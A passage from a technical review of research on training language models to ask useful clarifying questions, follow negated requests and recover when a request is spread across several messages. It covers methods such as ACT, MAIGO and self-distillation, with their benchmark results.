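3. If the model asked when it should have answered, or the reverse, its reply becomes the worse response in the pair.
4. Otherwise the conversation continues. A second language model plays the user and replies to any question, until the model being trained gives an answer.
5. If that answer is close enough to the correct one, the whole exchange becomes the better response in the pair. If not, it becomes the worse one.
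6. A DPO step updates the model on the resulting pair.

In one example, a user asks, "What were the total liabilities of IMFT?" The table gives $909 for 2019 and $1,305 for 2018, and the user means 2018. A model with ordinary supervised training answers $909. A model trained with ACT asks, "Which year are you asking about?" and then gives the right figure. ACT would penalise the answer "$909" during training even if the user had meant 2019, because the model should have asked which year. A check on the final answer alone would reward the guess in that case.

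The example comes from PACIFIC, a set of conversations about companies' financial tables. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that 16 per cent of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so a model that never asks makes the right choice between asking and answering 84 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore also report *macro F1*, the average of one F1 score for asking and one for answering. A model that never asks scores 0 for asking and about 91 for answering, so its macro F1 is about 46. Gemini Ultra, with ten example conversations in its prompt, made the right choice 84.5 per cent of the time but had a macro F1 of only 49.4.

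To find out which parts of ACT mattered, Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 50 conversations, leaving out one part at a time. The last column shows how much the model's final answer overlapped with the correct one in conversations where the model had asked a question.

| Training on 50 conversations | Choice to ask or answer (macro F1) | Answers after a question (F1) |
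|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| ACT with the actions in each pair drawn at random | 63.2 | 32.8 |
| ACT without on-policy samples | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| ACT with on-policy samples but no simulated user | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

With fixed pairs alone, the model chose better between asking and answering than after supervised training, but the answers it gave after asking a question were no better. Fresh samples improved both scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that Gemini's bad responses were too unlike what the model itself would write, and so were too easy to reject. Simulating the rest of the conversation then hardly changed the choice to ask, but raised the score for answers by another 7.1 points. This makes sense because only the simulation gives the model feedback on how it uses the user's reply.

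The row with random actions supports the earlier advice to pair responses that do different tasks. When a pair could contain two questions or two answers, the model did worse on both measures than it did after supervised training.

ACT's lead shrank as the data grew. With 250 conversations, it scored 89.6 for choosing whether to ask or answer and 62.0 for its answers after a question, against 86.9 and 56.7 for supervised training. The results were less clear on Abg-CoQA, a set of conversations about short texts. ACT's final answers there were closer to the correct ones than those of the other trained models, but its macro F1 stayed between 51 and 53, and a model that never asked would score about 47.

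### Asking and then using the reply

Chen and colleagues also tested ACT on database requests, where a program can check the result. They started from clear requests with known queries in SQL, the standard database language, and had Gemini remove some of the information. For example, "Which professionals live in the state of Indiana…?" became "Which ones live in the state of Indiana…?" Half of the requests in the resulting dataset are clear and half are ambiguous. Gemini Ultra wrote the right query for 31.2 per cent of the ambiguous requests without clarification, and for 77.0 per cent when its prompt included a clarifying question and the reply.

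| Conversations | Supervised: right action | Supervised: right query after asking | ACT: right action | ACT: right query after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77.4% | 13.9% | 80.8% | 38.1% |
| 100 | 97.2% | 34.3% | 99.2% | 49.6% |
| 250 | 99.8% | 50.7% | 99.9% | 53.0% |

With 100 conversations, supervised training taught the model almost perfectly when to ask, yet about two thirds of its queries after asking were wrong. Deciding to ask is therefore a different skill from using the conversation to get the right result. The model may ask about the wrong thing, ignore the reply, or make an execution error by writing faulty SQL despite interpreting the request correctly. Faulty SQL probably explains many of the failures, since the supervised model got only 43.3 per cent right over all requests, including clear ones. But it scored 9 points lower after asking than it did overall, whereas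 ACT scored about the same after asking (49.6 per cent) as overall (48.0 per cent).

The near-perfect choice of action may also be less impressive than it looks, because Gemini made the ambiguous requests from a few patterns. A model could learn to ask whenever a phrase like "which ones" appears, without considering what the user might mean.

Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, found a similar gap on PACIFIC with two other models. Before supervised training, both answered nearly every ambiguous question directly. Afterwards, Llama-3-8B asked for clarification on 68 per cent of them and Qwen2.5-7B on 71 per cent, and both remained almost as good as before at answering clear questions directly. But when they asked, Llama reached the right answer only 28 per cent of the time and Qwen only 18 per cent. Su and Healey conclude that the main difficulty is understanding the user's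 reply. Their set-up doesn't fully establish this, because the simulated user gave a useful reply only if the model's question matched the one in the dataset, so a model that asked about the wrong detail would usually fail too.

Li and colleagues reward the two skills separately. Their model earns 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, and gets nothing extra for answering one directly. Another reward measures how much the user's reply helped:

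value of a reply = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

A frozen copy of the model computes both probabilities. If the reply "2018" raises the probability of "$1,305" from 0.4 to 0.9, its value is log 2.25, or about 0.81. A reply to "Would you like the figure in dollars?" would have a value near zero. A supervised version of Qwen2.5-7B never asked clarifying questions, and its answers on PACIFIC had an F1 of 0.581. Reinforcement learning with these rewards raised that to 0.795. The model's answers after a question got worse when training left out the reward for useful replies, and it asked about far fewer of the ambiguous requests without the reward for asking at the right time.

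### Judging a question by the answers that follow

PACIFIC comes with labels for when to ask, but ordinary preference data doesn't. People who compare two responses usually see only the conversation so far, and a confident answer looks more complete than a question. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, propose *double-turn preferences*, which let the conversation run on before anyone judges it. Several annotators reply to the model's question according to what each of them meant, and see the answer that follows. The score of a question is

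score = number of annotators who then get the answer they wanted / number of annotators

A direct answer scores the share of annotators it happens to suit. In a tie, the direct answer wins.

In the earlier example, 100 people send a cover letter with the same request, and 50 of them want corrections, 30 an opinion and 20 a rewrite. Correcting every letter scores 0.5. Asking "Do you want corrections, comments or a new version?" scores 1 if the model then does what each person says. Asking "What job is the letter for?" scores 0.5 if the model then corrects every letter. That equals the score for correcting without asking, and ties go to not asking. The scoring therefore rewards a question only if it changes what the model does next. It doesn't require labels for whether a request is ambiguous.

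The experiments used short factual questions with answers from several people, and language models acted as the annotators. Each model wrote six possible clarifying questions for every factual question. Zhang and colleagues then trained copies of each model with DPO on the same clarifying questions, changing only how they ranked those questions. The table shows the F1 between the models' answers and the answers that different users wanted.

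| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, supervised training only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, DPO with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO with double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, DPO with double-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

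Ranking clarifying questions by their consequences beat the ordinary reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Asking helped even when the user's question had only one answer. On these questions, Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked first. Zhang and colleagues count this as a further benefit of asking, but their simulated user could see the correct answer. They removed replies that contained the answer, though a reply can still narrow down the options without naming it. A real person who asks who wrote a novel usually can't give hints about the author. Some of the improvement may therefore come from hints about the answer rather than a better understanding of the request.

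The models that could choose whether to ask gained much less. Llama 2 answered 44 per cent of the questions directly, and its choices agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7 per cent of the time, against 52.1 per cent for random choices in the same proportions. It was better at recognising clear questions that it could answer correctly, with an accuracy of 61.9 per cent against 55.4 per cent for random choices. It seems to have learned more about when it needed help than about when a question had several meanings.

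### Needless questions

Training a model to ask clarifying questions can make it ask too many. Li and colleagues' model asked for clarification on 87.3 per cent of the ambiguous questions in PACIFIC and 26.0 per cent of the clear ones, which are much more common. If 16 of every 100 questions are ambiguous, the model asks for clarification on about 14 of those and about 22 of the 84 clear ones, so roughly three in five of its requests for clarification are needless.

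*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) describes several kinds of needless question. A model may interpret a request correctly and still ask "is this what you mean?", or ask about a point the user has already settled in slightly different words. It may also ask about something the user never raised, such as whether a bar chart is the best choice.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, penalized clarifying questions so that they could be weighed against wrong guesses. In their task, a shopper asks something like "What size is that jacket?" and the model must identify the item the shopper means. It gains 1 point for the right item, loses 1 for a wrong one and loses 0.1 for each question, with at most three questions. If the model's best guess is right with probability p, guessing scores 2p − 1 on average. If one question would be enough to identify the item, asking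 scores 0.9, so it is better to ask when p is below 0.95.

Without training, Qwen2.5-7B asked a question on 51.9 per cent of the turns that needed none and failed to ask on 73.9 per cent of the ambiguous turns. Its average reward was 0.486, lower than the 0.584 it would have earned by never asking. Most of its questions were offers to add something to the basket or help with something else, so counting question marks would have greatly overstated how often it sought clarification.

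Supervised training on the choices of an ideal player raised the reward to 0.938. The trained model asked a question on every ambiguous turn and never on a clear one. But the prompt listed the possible items, and on a clear turn the list had only one entry, so the model could tell from the list whether it needed to ask. Deciding when to stop asking was harder than deciding whether to ask. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the model from one of five training runs answered after a single question in 84 per cent of the cases that needed two or three.

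Khebour and Krishnaswamy avoided this by freezing the supervised model and training only a small component that chooses between its proposed question and its proposed answer. The component learned to ask as long as more than one item remained possible. It earned 0.940 on average, barely more than supervised training, but didn't need an ideal player to copy during reinforcement learning. In both cases the simulated shopper always replied accurately, but real people don't always do so.

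Other training methods also encourage models to be selective about the questions they ask. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) penalizes questions about complete problems, so that the model can't succeed by always asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains one version of a model with a simulated user who may stop replying at any time, to encourage it to ask its most valuable questions first.

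Zhang, Bao and colleagues report that their method, DialogGRPO, trained a model to ask about more than 88 per cent of vague requests without asking too often about complete ones. They made the vague requests by removing information from real ones. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article", which no longer identifies the task. The method also worked on two other datasets without further training, so the model had probably not just learned to recognize traces of this editing.

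DialogGRPO discourages useless questions less strongly than ACT does. An external model proposes several questions for each point in a conversation, and each question gets an advantage A based on how much missing information it brings out and how good the later answer is. Training then pushes up the probability of every proposed question with a weight of exp(A/β), which is always positive. If β is 1, a useful question with an advantage of 1 has a weight of 2.72, and a useless one with an advantage of −1 still has a weight of 0.37. Zhang, Bao and colleagues call the useless questions negative examples, but the probability of a useless question falls only if the probabilities of better questions rise enough to push it down.

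### Whether asking repairs a misreading

When a model replies "Do you want comments, or should I edit it?", it has detected that the request allows more than one task but hasn't determined which one the person wants. Once the person answers "just comments", they get the right response without the model having to infer the task. The model may still be as likely as before to misread "look over" when it guesses.

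However, the question about IMFT gives no reason to prefer 2018 over 2019, so a model that stops guessing there has improved. Sometimes even the user doesn't yet know what they want. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, point out that people may discover what they mean by a description such as "original" only when they see a system apply it. Someone who wants a letter "looked over" may likewise choose between comments and edits only when the model offers both.

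But if someone writes "Can you look over my speech? I'm on in five minutes", the context makes the meaning clear, and asking whether to rewrite the speech wastes their time. To avoid asking needlessly, a model has to estimate how likely each reading is. With Khebour and Krishnaswamy's rewards, for instance, it has to estimate whether one reading is more than 95 per cent likely. If a model judged well when to ask about new kinds of request, that would therefore be some evidence that it reads requests better.

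The experiments provide little of this evidence. The shopping task reveals which turns are ambiguous, the database requests follow a few patterns, and Zhang and colleagues' Llama 2 could hardly distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. ACT's results on PACIFIC are the most encouraging, because the model learned to ask about some questions and answer others. But Chen and colleagues assume that the dataset's labels correctly mark when a question is necessary, and they don't report whether the model's first guesses became more accurate.

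Asking a clarifying question is safer than guessing, but it helps only if the model can use the reply. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), models had to identify the object that a description referred to, and people answered the models' clarifying questions. The answers made the models more confident but, in most conditions, slightly less accurate. The simulated conversations in ACT address this weakness, so they are more valuable than training a model only to decide whether to ask.

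### Requests that say what not to do

Asking for clarification doesn't help when the model ignores something the person clearly wrote. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which can be answered with any city except Madrid. When eight models had answered the ordinary question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71 per cent of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40 per cent. Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

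Robots that follow written commands have a similar problem. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) tested three control models that had learned only from positive commands. The models carried out 1 to 15 per cent of negated commands successfully. Training on examples of negated commands raised this to 69 to 89 per cent. A method called NegaAlign, which uses no recorded movements for negated commands, reached 88.45 per cent with the best of the three models. That model evidently had the physical skills already and needed to learn to apply them to negated commands.

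Yoon and colleagues compared four ways of training Gemma 3 12B on about 15,000 negated questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions:

- Unlikelihood training penalises the original answer, here "Madrid".
- Supervised fine-tuning uses an alternative such as "Paris", which the researchers took from the model's answers to other questions of the same kind.
- DPO uses the alternative as the better response and the original answer as the worse one.
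- *Adaptive Logit Inversion Training* (ALiT), their own method, strengthens the model's existing reaction to the negation.

ALiT compares the logits for the plain question with those for the negated one and amplifies the difference. Suppose negating the question lowers the logit for "Madrid" from 10 to 7 and raises the logit for "Paris", the runner-up, from 6 to 6.5. Madrid's lead shrinks from 4 to 0.5, but it still ranks first. ALiT multiplies the changes by the smallest number that puts an alternative ahead by as much as "Madrid" led originally, so the correction is larger when the original answer was more confident. Here that number is about 2.3, which gives "Madrid" 3.1 and "Paris" 7.1, and training moves the model towards these values.

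All four methods also included a term that kept the answers to ordinary questions stable. The researchers tested the models on new PopQA questions and on five other datasets, including reasoning problems and questions about pictures. They measured how often the answer changed and what share of the changed answers were the right kind, such as a city when the question asked for one. Multiplying these two rates gives the share of usable answers.

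| Training | PopQA: changed | Of these, right kind | Usable | Other datasets: changed | Of these, right kind | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 58% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 45% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 54.0% | 54% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 52% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 42.8% | 43% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 52% |
| Supervised | 96.8% | 100.0% | 97% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 86% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 99.9% | 96% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 83% |

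Models trained with unlikelihood training or DPO gave the penalised answer least often, but on new PopQA questions they gave fewer usable answers than the untrained model. The training suppressed "Madrid" and often left the model answering with something that wasn't a city.

The softmax formula alone would predict a better outcome, since the other likely answers are also cities. Shared parameters probably explain the difference, because penalising one city can also lower the probability of similar ones. "Paris" and "Madrid" are also the sort of similar pair that can cause likelihood displacement under DPO, but Yoon and colleagues didn't measure whether it did.

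The supervised model does well on average, but it gives mostly the same answer to every question of a given kind. On PopQA, the most frequent answer for each kind of question made up about 92 per cent of its answers, compared with 9 per cent before training. A model that says "Paris" whenever it is asked what is not a capital will be right about Spain and wrong about France. Yoon and colleagues found this pattern by separating out the questions whose original answer was also the model's most frequent reply to negated questions. Supervised training reduced the share of changed answers on these questions from 34.2 to 18.8 per cent, while raising it from 53.2 to 94.8 per cent on the others. Despite its high average, the model has learned a fixed rule much like "give an opinion whenever the words 'look over' appear".

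ALiT kept the answers nearly as varied as before and improved results on both groups of questions, but when the original answer was the model's favourite, the answer still changed only 40.2 per cent of the time. ALiT comes closest to repair because it makes the model act more strongly on a negation that it had already partly taken into account. However, all the training and test questions used "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", which are only some of the ways people rule things out. Someone who writes "comments only, please" or "leave the wording alone" is also ruling out a rewrite, and the experiment doesn't show whether the training would help with such requests.

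## Experiments that split a request across several messages

People often spread a request over several messages. Someone may write "Can you look over my cover letter?", then "It's for a nursing job", and then "I sent it yesterday, I just want to know how it comes across." By the third message it is clear that they want an opinion. But if a model rewrote the letter after the first message, that rewrite is now in the conversation, and the model may keep improving it.

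### The same task in one message or several

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models perform when information arrives bit by bit. They took 600 tasks from existing tests and cut each request into pieces. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is 5 hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages mention his sister, the 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably say 3 hours and then have to revise.

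Each model received every task in three forms:

- complete, with the original request in one message
- listed, with all the pieces as bullet points in one message
- split, with at most one piece per message and a reply from the model after each

The complete form shows whether the model can do the task at all, and the listed form shows whether cutting up the request lost any information. If a model does well on both but badly on the split form, the problem comes from spreading the request over several messages.

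GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing the piece that fitted best at each point and rephrasing it. Nobody told the tested model that more details would follow. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so the split form allowed several attempts.

Scores on the split form were still 39 per cent lower than on the complete form, averaged over 15 models and six kinds of task. On the listed form, models kept 95.1 per cent of their performance. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, had these scores out of 100:

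| Form | Python functions | Database queries | Tool calls | School maths | Table captions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.6 | 93.0 | 94.7 | 91.7 | 54.6 | 26.5 |
| Listed | 88.7 | 86.5 | 98.5 | 89.7 | 54.4 | 26.8 |
| Split | 72.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 | 70.7 | 28.6 | 13.3 |

In a smaller experiment with 31 tasks, splitting the request across two messages made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini much less reliable. Splitting it into more pieces, up to eight, made little further difference.

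Laban and colleagues divided the drop in performance into two parts. A model's *aptitude* on a task is the 90th percentile of its scores over ten runs, or roughly its score in a good run. Its *unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and the 10th percentile. Splitting the request lowered aptitude by 16 per cent and raised unreliability by 112 per cent, so good and bad runs of the same task were about 50 points apart.

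This division is less informative than it looks, because four of the six kinds of task have only right and wrong answers. If a model gets such a task right in two to eight of its ten runs, its aptitude and its unreliability both come out at 100. A model that drops from ten successes to six therefore loses only reliability by this measure, whatever the cause. The result does show that models can often still solve the task in a split conversation, though not consistently. Unreliability was still about 30 when sampling randomness was at its minimum for both the model and the simulated user.

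Laban and colleagues attribute the failures to four behaviors. Models answer too early, filling in missing details with assumptions. They rely on their own earlier attempts, so their answers grow longer. They give the first and last messages more weight than the ones in between. They also write long replies, which tend to contain more assumptions. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the other models.

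Repeating the information only partly helped. When the user restated everything in a final message, GPT-4o's average over four kinds of task rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 when the complete request came in a single message. The final message contained the whole request, so something earlier in the conversation was still lowering the score.

Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than their simulated ones, because the simulated users always supplied every detail. But *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that a third of the user messages in its human conversations only repeated information. Repetition helps, so real users may in this respect be easier to understand than simulated users that mention each detail only once.

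### Newer models

The models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Laban's team repeated the test with newer models, and the average loss shrank from 39 to 33 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026). Some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on the Python tasks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kinds of task on five models. Splitting the requests lowered scores by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, since GPT-4o lost about 28 points in Laban and colleagues' own experiment. Within this test, GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest OpenAI model, lost almost a third less than GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete requests but didn't have the smallest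 loss, so being good at the tasks doesn't guarantee a small loss when requests are split.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before they answer, and at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance when a request was split across several messages. Some of the other systems lost accuracy as soon as the question was turned into a set of conversational clues. Others found the right documents but failed to use them over several messages.

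### Whether the model gets lost or misreads the user

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the idea that models are simply unreliable. They consider early guesses reasonable for a model that has learned to be helpful. The trouble, in their view, is that the model guesses what an average user would want. When the actual user adds a detail without objecting to the guess, the model may take this as approval. They write the probability of a response R in a conversation C as a sum over the tasks I that the user might intend:

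P(R | C) = sum over I of P(R | I) × P(I | C)

The first factor measures how well the model carries out a task, and the second measures how well it reads the conversation. If a model infers the right task 60 per cent of the time, and then does it correctly 95 per cent of the time, it will succeed in 57 per cent of conversations, assuming that a misreading never leads to a correct answer.

Their remedy is a *mediator*, a model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request. Another model first writes rules for the mediator by comparing failed split conversations with the complete versions, using five examples of each kind of task. The assistant then responds to the rewritten request. The table gives average scores over the four kinds of task with right and wrong answers. (The figure for GPT-5.2 on complete requests is the mean of its four task scores.)

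| Model | Complete | Split | Split, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking mode | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

For GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary of the conversation raised the average to only 54.7, and a tool that stores and retrieves facts raised it to only 56.5, so remembering the details was evidently not the main difficulty.

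Liu and colleagues go further and argue that neither larger models nor better training can solve the problem, because the user's messages leave out information. Information is missing early in the conversation, when any answer has to be a guess, but the user has supplied all of it by the last message of this test. Models do almost as well on a list of the same pieces as on the original request. Some newer models also have smaller losses, which counts against the argument.

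Rewriting the conversation also removes the assistant's earlier replies, so the mediator's success doesn't settle the dispute. In Liu and colleagues' example, one of the mediator's rules is to take details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. The improvement could come from interpreting the user better, from removing the replies, or from both.

Two experiments kept the user's messages unchanged and altered only the model's replies. In one, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, took finished conversations, deleted all of the model's earlier replies and had the same model write the final answer again. Accuracy rose from 16.75 to 54.45 per cent on tool calls, from 60.20 to 78.01 per cent on maths, and by about 5 points each on database queries and Python functions. Much of the trouble with tool calls and maths therefore came from the model's own earlier replies.

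Li and colleagues found a smaller and more mixed effect when they replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged." Across five models and six kinds of task, the average score rose by only 2.7 points, roughly a seventh of the average loss from splitting. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tool calls but fell by 13.3 on programming, presumably because the earlier replies contained useful code. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the change fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations but caused 195 of 1,329 successful ones to fail.

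The two explanations overlap. A model that answers "3 hours" too early has filled a gap in the request with an assumption, which is a misreading, and its own reply then helps that misreading persist after the user has mentioned the melting. Neither explanation covers every failure, though. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B never attempted an answer in 22.2 per cent of its split maths conversations. These make up about two fifths of its failures, and the model can't have been misled by its own answer in them because it didn't give one.

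### Training towards the response to the complete request

Telling a model to wait until it has all the details doesn't work reliably. When Chen and colleagues added such a rule to the prompt, accuracy on split maths problems rose for two of five models and fell for the other three, in one case from 44.7 to 31.3 per cent. They and two other groups therefore turned to self-distillation, in which the teacher is the model given the complete request and the student is the same model given the request in pieces. Both have the same facts, but the teacher gets them all together, whereas in learning from complaints the teacher has information that the student lacked.

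Found in Conversation trains a model in two stages. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on split maths problems, which teaches the model to hold back or ask for missing details, and to answer after the last message. In the second, the model writes its own intermediate replies, and a frozen copy that sees only the listed request writes the final answer. Training then moves the model's probabilities for the tokens of that answer closer to the frozen copy's. The intermediate replies are on-policy, but the model does not train on its own mistaken final answers because the frozen copy writes the final answer.

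In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the student write the final answer too, in a method they call canonical-context distillation. The teacher is a frozen copy that sees the complete request. If the student writes "3 hours" in the snowball problem, the teacher gives the "3" a low probability, so the "3" becomes a negative example without anyone labelling it. Lin and colleagues train only on the final answer, because a teacher with the complete request would penalise sensible replies to the first few messages.

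Zheng and colleagues' method, MAIGO, avoids that difficulty and trains the intermediate replies as well. For these, the teacher receives the user's messages so far, without the model's earlier replies. For the final answer, it receives all the user's messages followed by the complete request. About one training step in five uses only complete requests, to preserve the model's performance on them.

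| Method and model | Tested on | Split: before | Split: after | Complete: before | Complete: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in Conversation, Llama-3.2-3B | Maths | 39.2 | 60.4 | 62.5 | 58.3 |
| Found in Conversation, Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 44.7 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 |
| Found in Conversation, Phi-4 (14B) | Maths | 61.2 | 82.4 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| MAIGO, Qwen2.5-7B | Four kinds of task, all trained | 52.8 | 66.1 | 79.3 | 78.6 |
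| Canonical-context distillation, Qwen3-8B | Maths | 65.9 | 82.5 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| Canonical-context distillation, Qwen3-8B | Code, tool calls and database queries, none trained | 48.8 | 68.0 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Canonical-context distillation, Qwen3-8B | Captions and summaries, none trained | 19.4 | 22.9 | 28.4 | 27.9 |

Found in Conversation closed 75 to 100 per cent of the gap on maths between the split and listed forms in all five of its models. Fine-tuning alone raised Llama-3.1-8B from 44.7 to 55.6 per cent. Distillation after fixed intermediate replies raised it to 60.0, and distillation after fresh replies from the model itself raised it to 71.7. A model evidently learns to recover from its earlier replies best when the training conversations contain the kind of reply it actually writes.

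MAIGO also did better than rewarding correct answers with GRPO, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on split requests only from 52.8 to 55.2. But most of MAIGO's gain came from tool calls, which went from 17.8 to 46.8 per cent. Deleting the untrained model's replies had brought tool calls to 54.45 per cent, so on that task a simple deletion may work at least as well as the training. (The two experiments scored answers slightly differently.)

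### Tasks outside the training data

Lin and colleagues provide the best evidence that such training carries over to other tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 6,000 conversations, all about maths, and its average score on split requests in the other five kinds of task rose from 36.9 to 49.8 per cent. The model therefore probably didn't just learn a trick for split maths problems. However, ordinary supervised training on the same conversations raised that average to 46.1 per cent, even though it didn't help with maths. Much of the transfer may therefore come from practice at answering after a long, messy conversation rather than from the distillation itself.

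The results also varied between models. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on split maths problems, the task it was trained on, rose only from 55.2 to 56.9 per cent, while its average on the other tasks rose from 29.1 to 45.0.

The maths-trained models in Found in Conversation needed a little further training for new tasks, so Chen and colleagues fine-tuned them on 45 to 67 examples of tool calls or 96 to 201 of database queries before testing them. Llama-3.1-8B then scored 84.9 per cent on split tool calls, up from 45.0, and 62.0 per cent on split database queries, up from 31.4. Some of this gain comes from the extra examples. After training, Phi-4 scored 89.0 per cent on split tool calls, well above its 74.5 per cent on complete ones before training, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to Phi-4 learning the required format from the examples.

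MAIGO's main results come from training a separate set of added weights for each kind of task. A single set trained on all four kinds averaged 68.3 per cent on split requests and 78.3 per cent on complete ones, but the test included only kinds of task that were also in the training data.

Most models lost little performance on complete requests, but Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on listed maths problems fell by 7.6 points after training with Found in Conversation. Chen and colleagues suspect that such a small model has too little spare capacity for the new behaviour. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B's average score on listed captions and summaries fell from 22.6 to 18.5.

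Lin and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B complete maths problems together with a wrong solution that it had supposedly written earlier. This lowered the untrained model's accuracy from 90.2 to 33.0 per cent, while the trained model still reached 89.3 per cent. It would be a problem, however, if the trained model had learned to disregard its earlier replies altogether, since people write things like "use the second version you suggested". In a separate test, it could use an earlier reply when the task required it, but Lin and colleagues describe this as a narrow check.

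### What the model can learn from itself

In all three methods, the target comes from the model's own response to a complete request, so the gains reflect better use of an ability the model already had. A stronger teacher didn't help. When Lin and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model to teach Qwen3-8B, accuracy on split maths problems reached only 69.9 per cent, compared with 82.5 when the model taught itself. When Chen and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B teach Llama-3.2-3B by standard distillation, the smaller model's score fell from 39.2 to 30.7 per cent.

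Gains that extend to new kinds of task are reasonable evidence of repair. The model could already work out the intended task from a complete request, and after training it acts on the same intention when the details arrive one at a time. But the users in these conversations gave every necessary detail and seldom changed their minds. In a test of only 20 problems, Chen and colleagues had simulated users state a wrong number first and correct it later. Llama-3.1-8B solved 69.5 per cent of these problems, against 71.0 per cent without the false starts.

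The methods help much less when the complete request is itself ambiguous. Suppose the whole request is "Can you look over my cover letter? It's for a nursing job, and the deadline is tomorrow." If the teacher responds with a rewrite 60 per cent of the time, training will push the student towards rewriting 60 per cent of the time when the same details come in three messages. The student becomes more consistent, but someone who wanted an opinion is just as likely to get a rewrite.

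Asking a question could help this person, but canonical-context distillation doesn't train the model to ask. Found in Conversation does, but its training data only includes questions about details that the simulated user is about to reveal. "Do you want comments, or should I edit it?" would be left out if the original request didn't contain the answer. To learn what the person meant by "look over", the model needs information that isn't in the complete request, such as the person's reaction to the rewrite.

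## Records of real conversations and users' corrections

Someone who gets an unwanted rewrite of their cover letter may reply, "I only wanted to know what you think." That reply supplies what the original request left out, so nobody has to pay an annotator to guess it.

Some replies reveal more than others about what a person wanted. In the earlier example, 100 people ask a model to look over their letters, of whom 50 want corrections, 30 an opinion and 20 a rewrite. Suppose the model rewrites every letter, and 40 per cent of the people who wanted something else complain. That makes 20 complaints from people who wanted corrections and 12 from people who wanted an opinion. A complaint that says only "that's not what I asked for" rules out a rewrite, but leaves corrections more likely than an opinion. A complaint that also says what the person wanted removes that uncertainty. The other 68 people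 don't complain, although the model misread 48 of their requests.

### Kinds of negative feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), divided negative feedback in real chats into four kinds:

- *Rephrasing*: the user puts the request another way, as in "By house, I mean apartments, not condo."
- *Pointing out an error with a correction*: the user objects and explains what was wrong or how to fix it, often starting with "No, I wanted…"
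- *Pointing out an error without a correction*: the user says only that the response is wrong.
- *Asking for more*: the user asks for something that they expected the response to contain.

Rephrasing and asking for more were the most common kinds of user feedback in the data. Users who ask for more may not sound dissatisfied, and the response they got may have been correct in what it covered, so it is a doubtful negative example.

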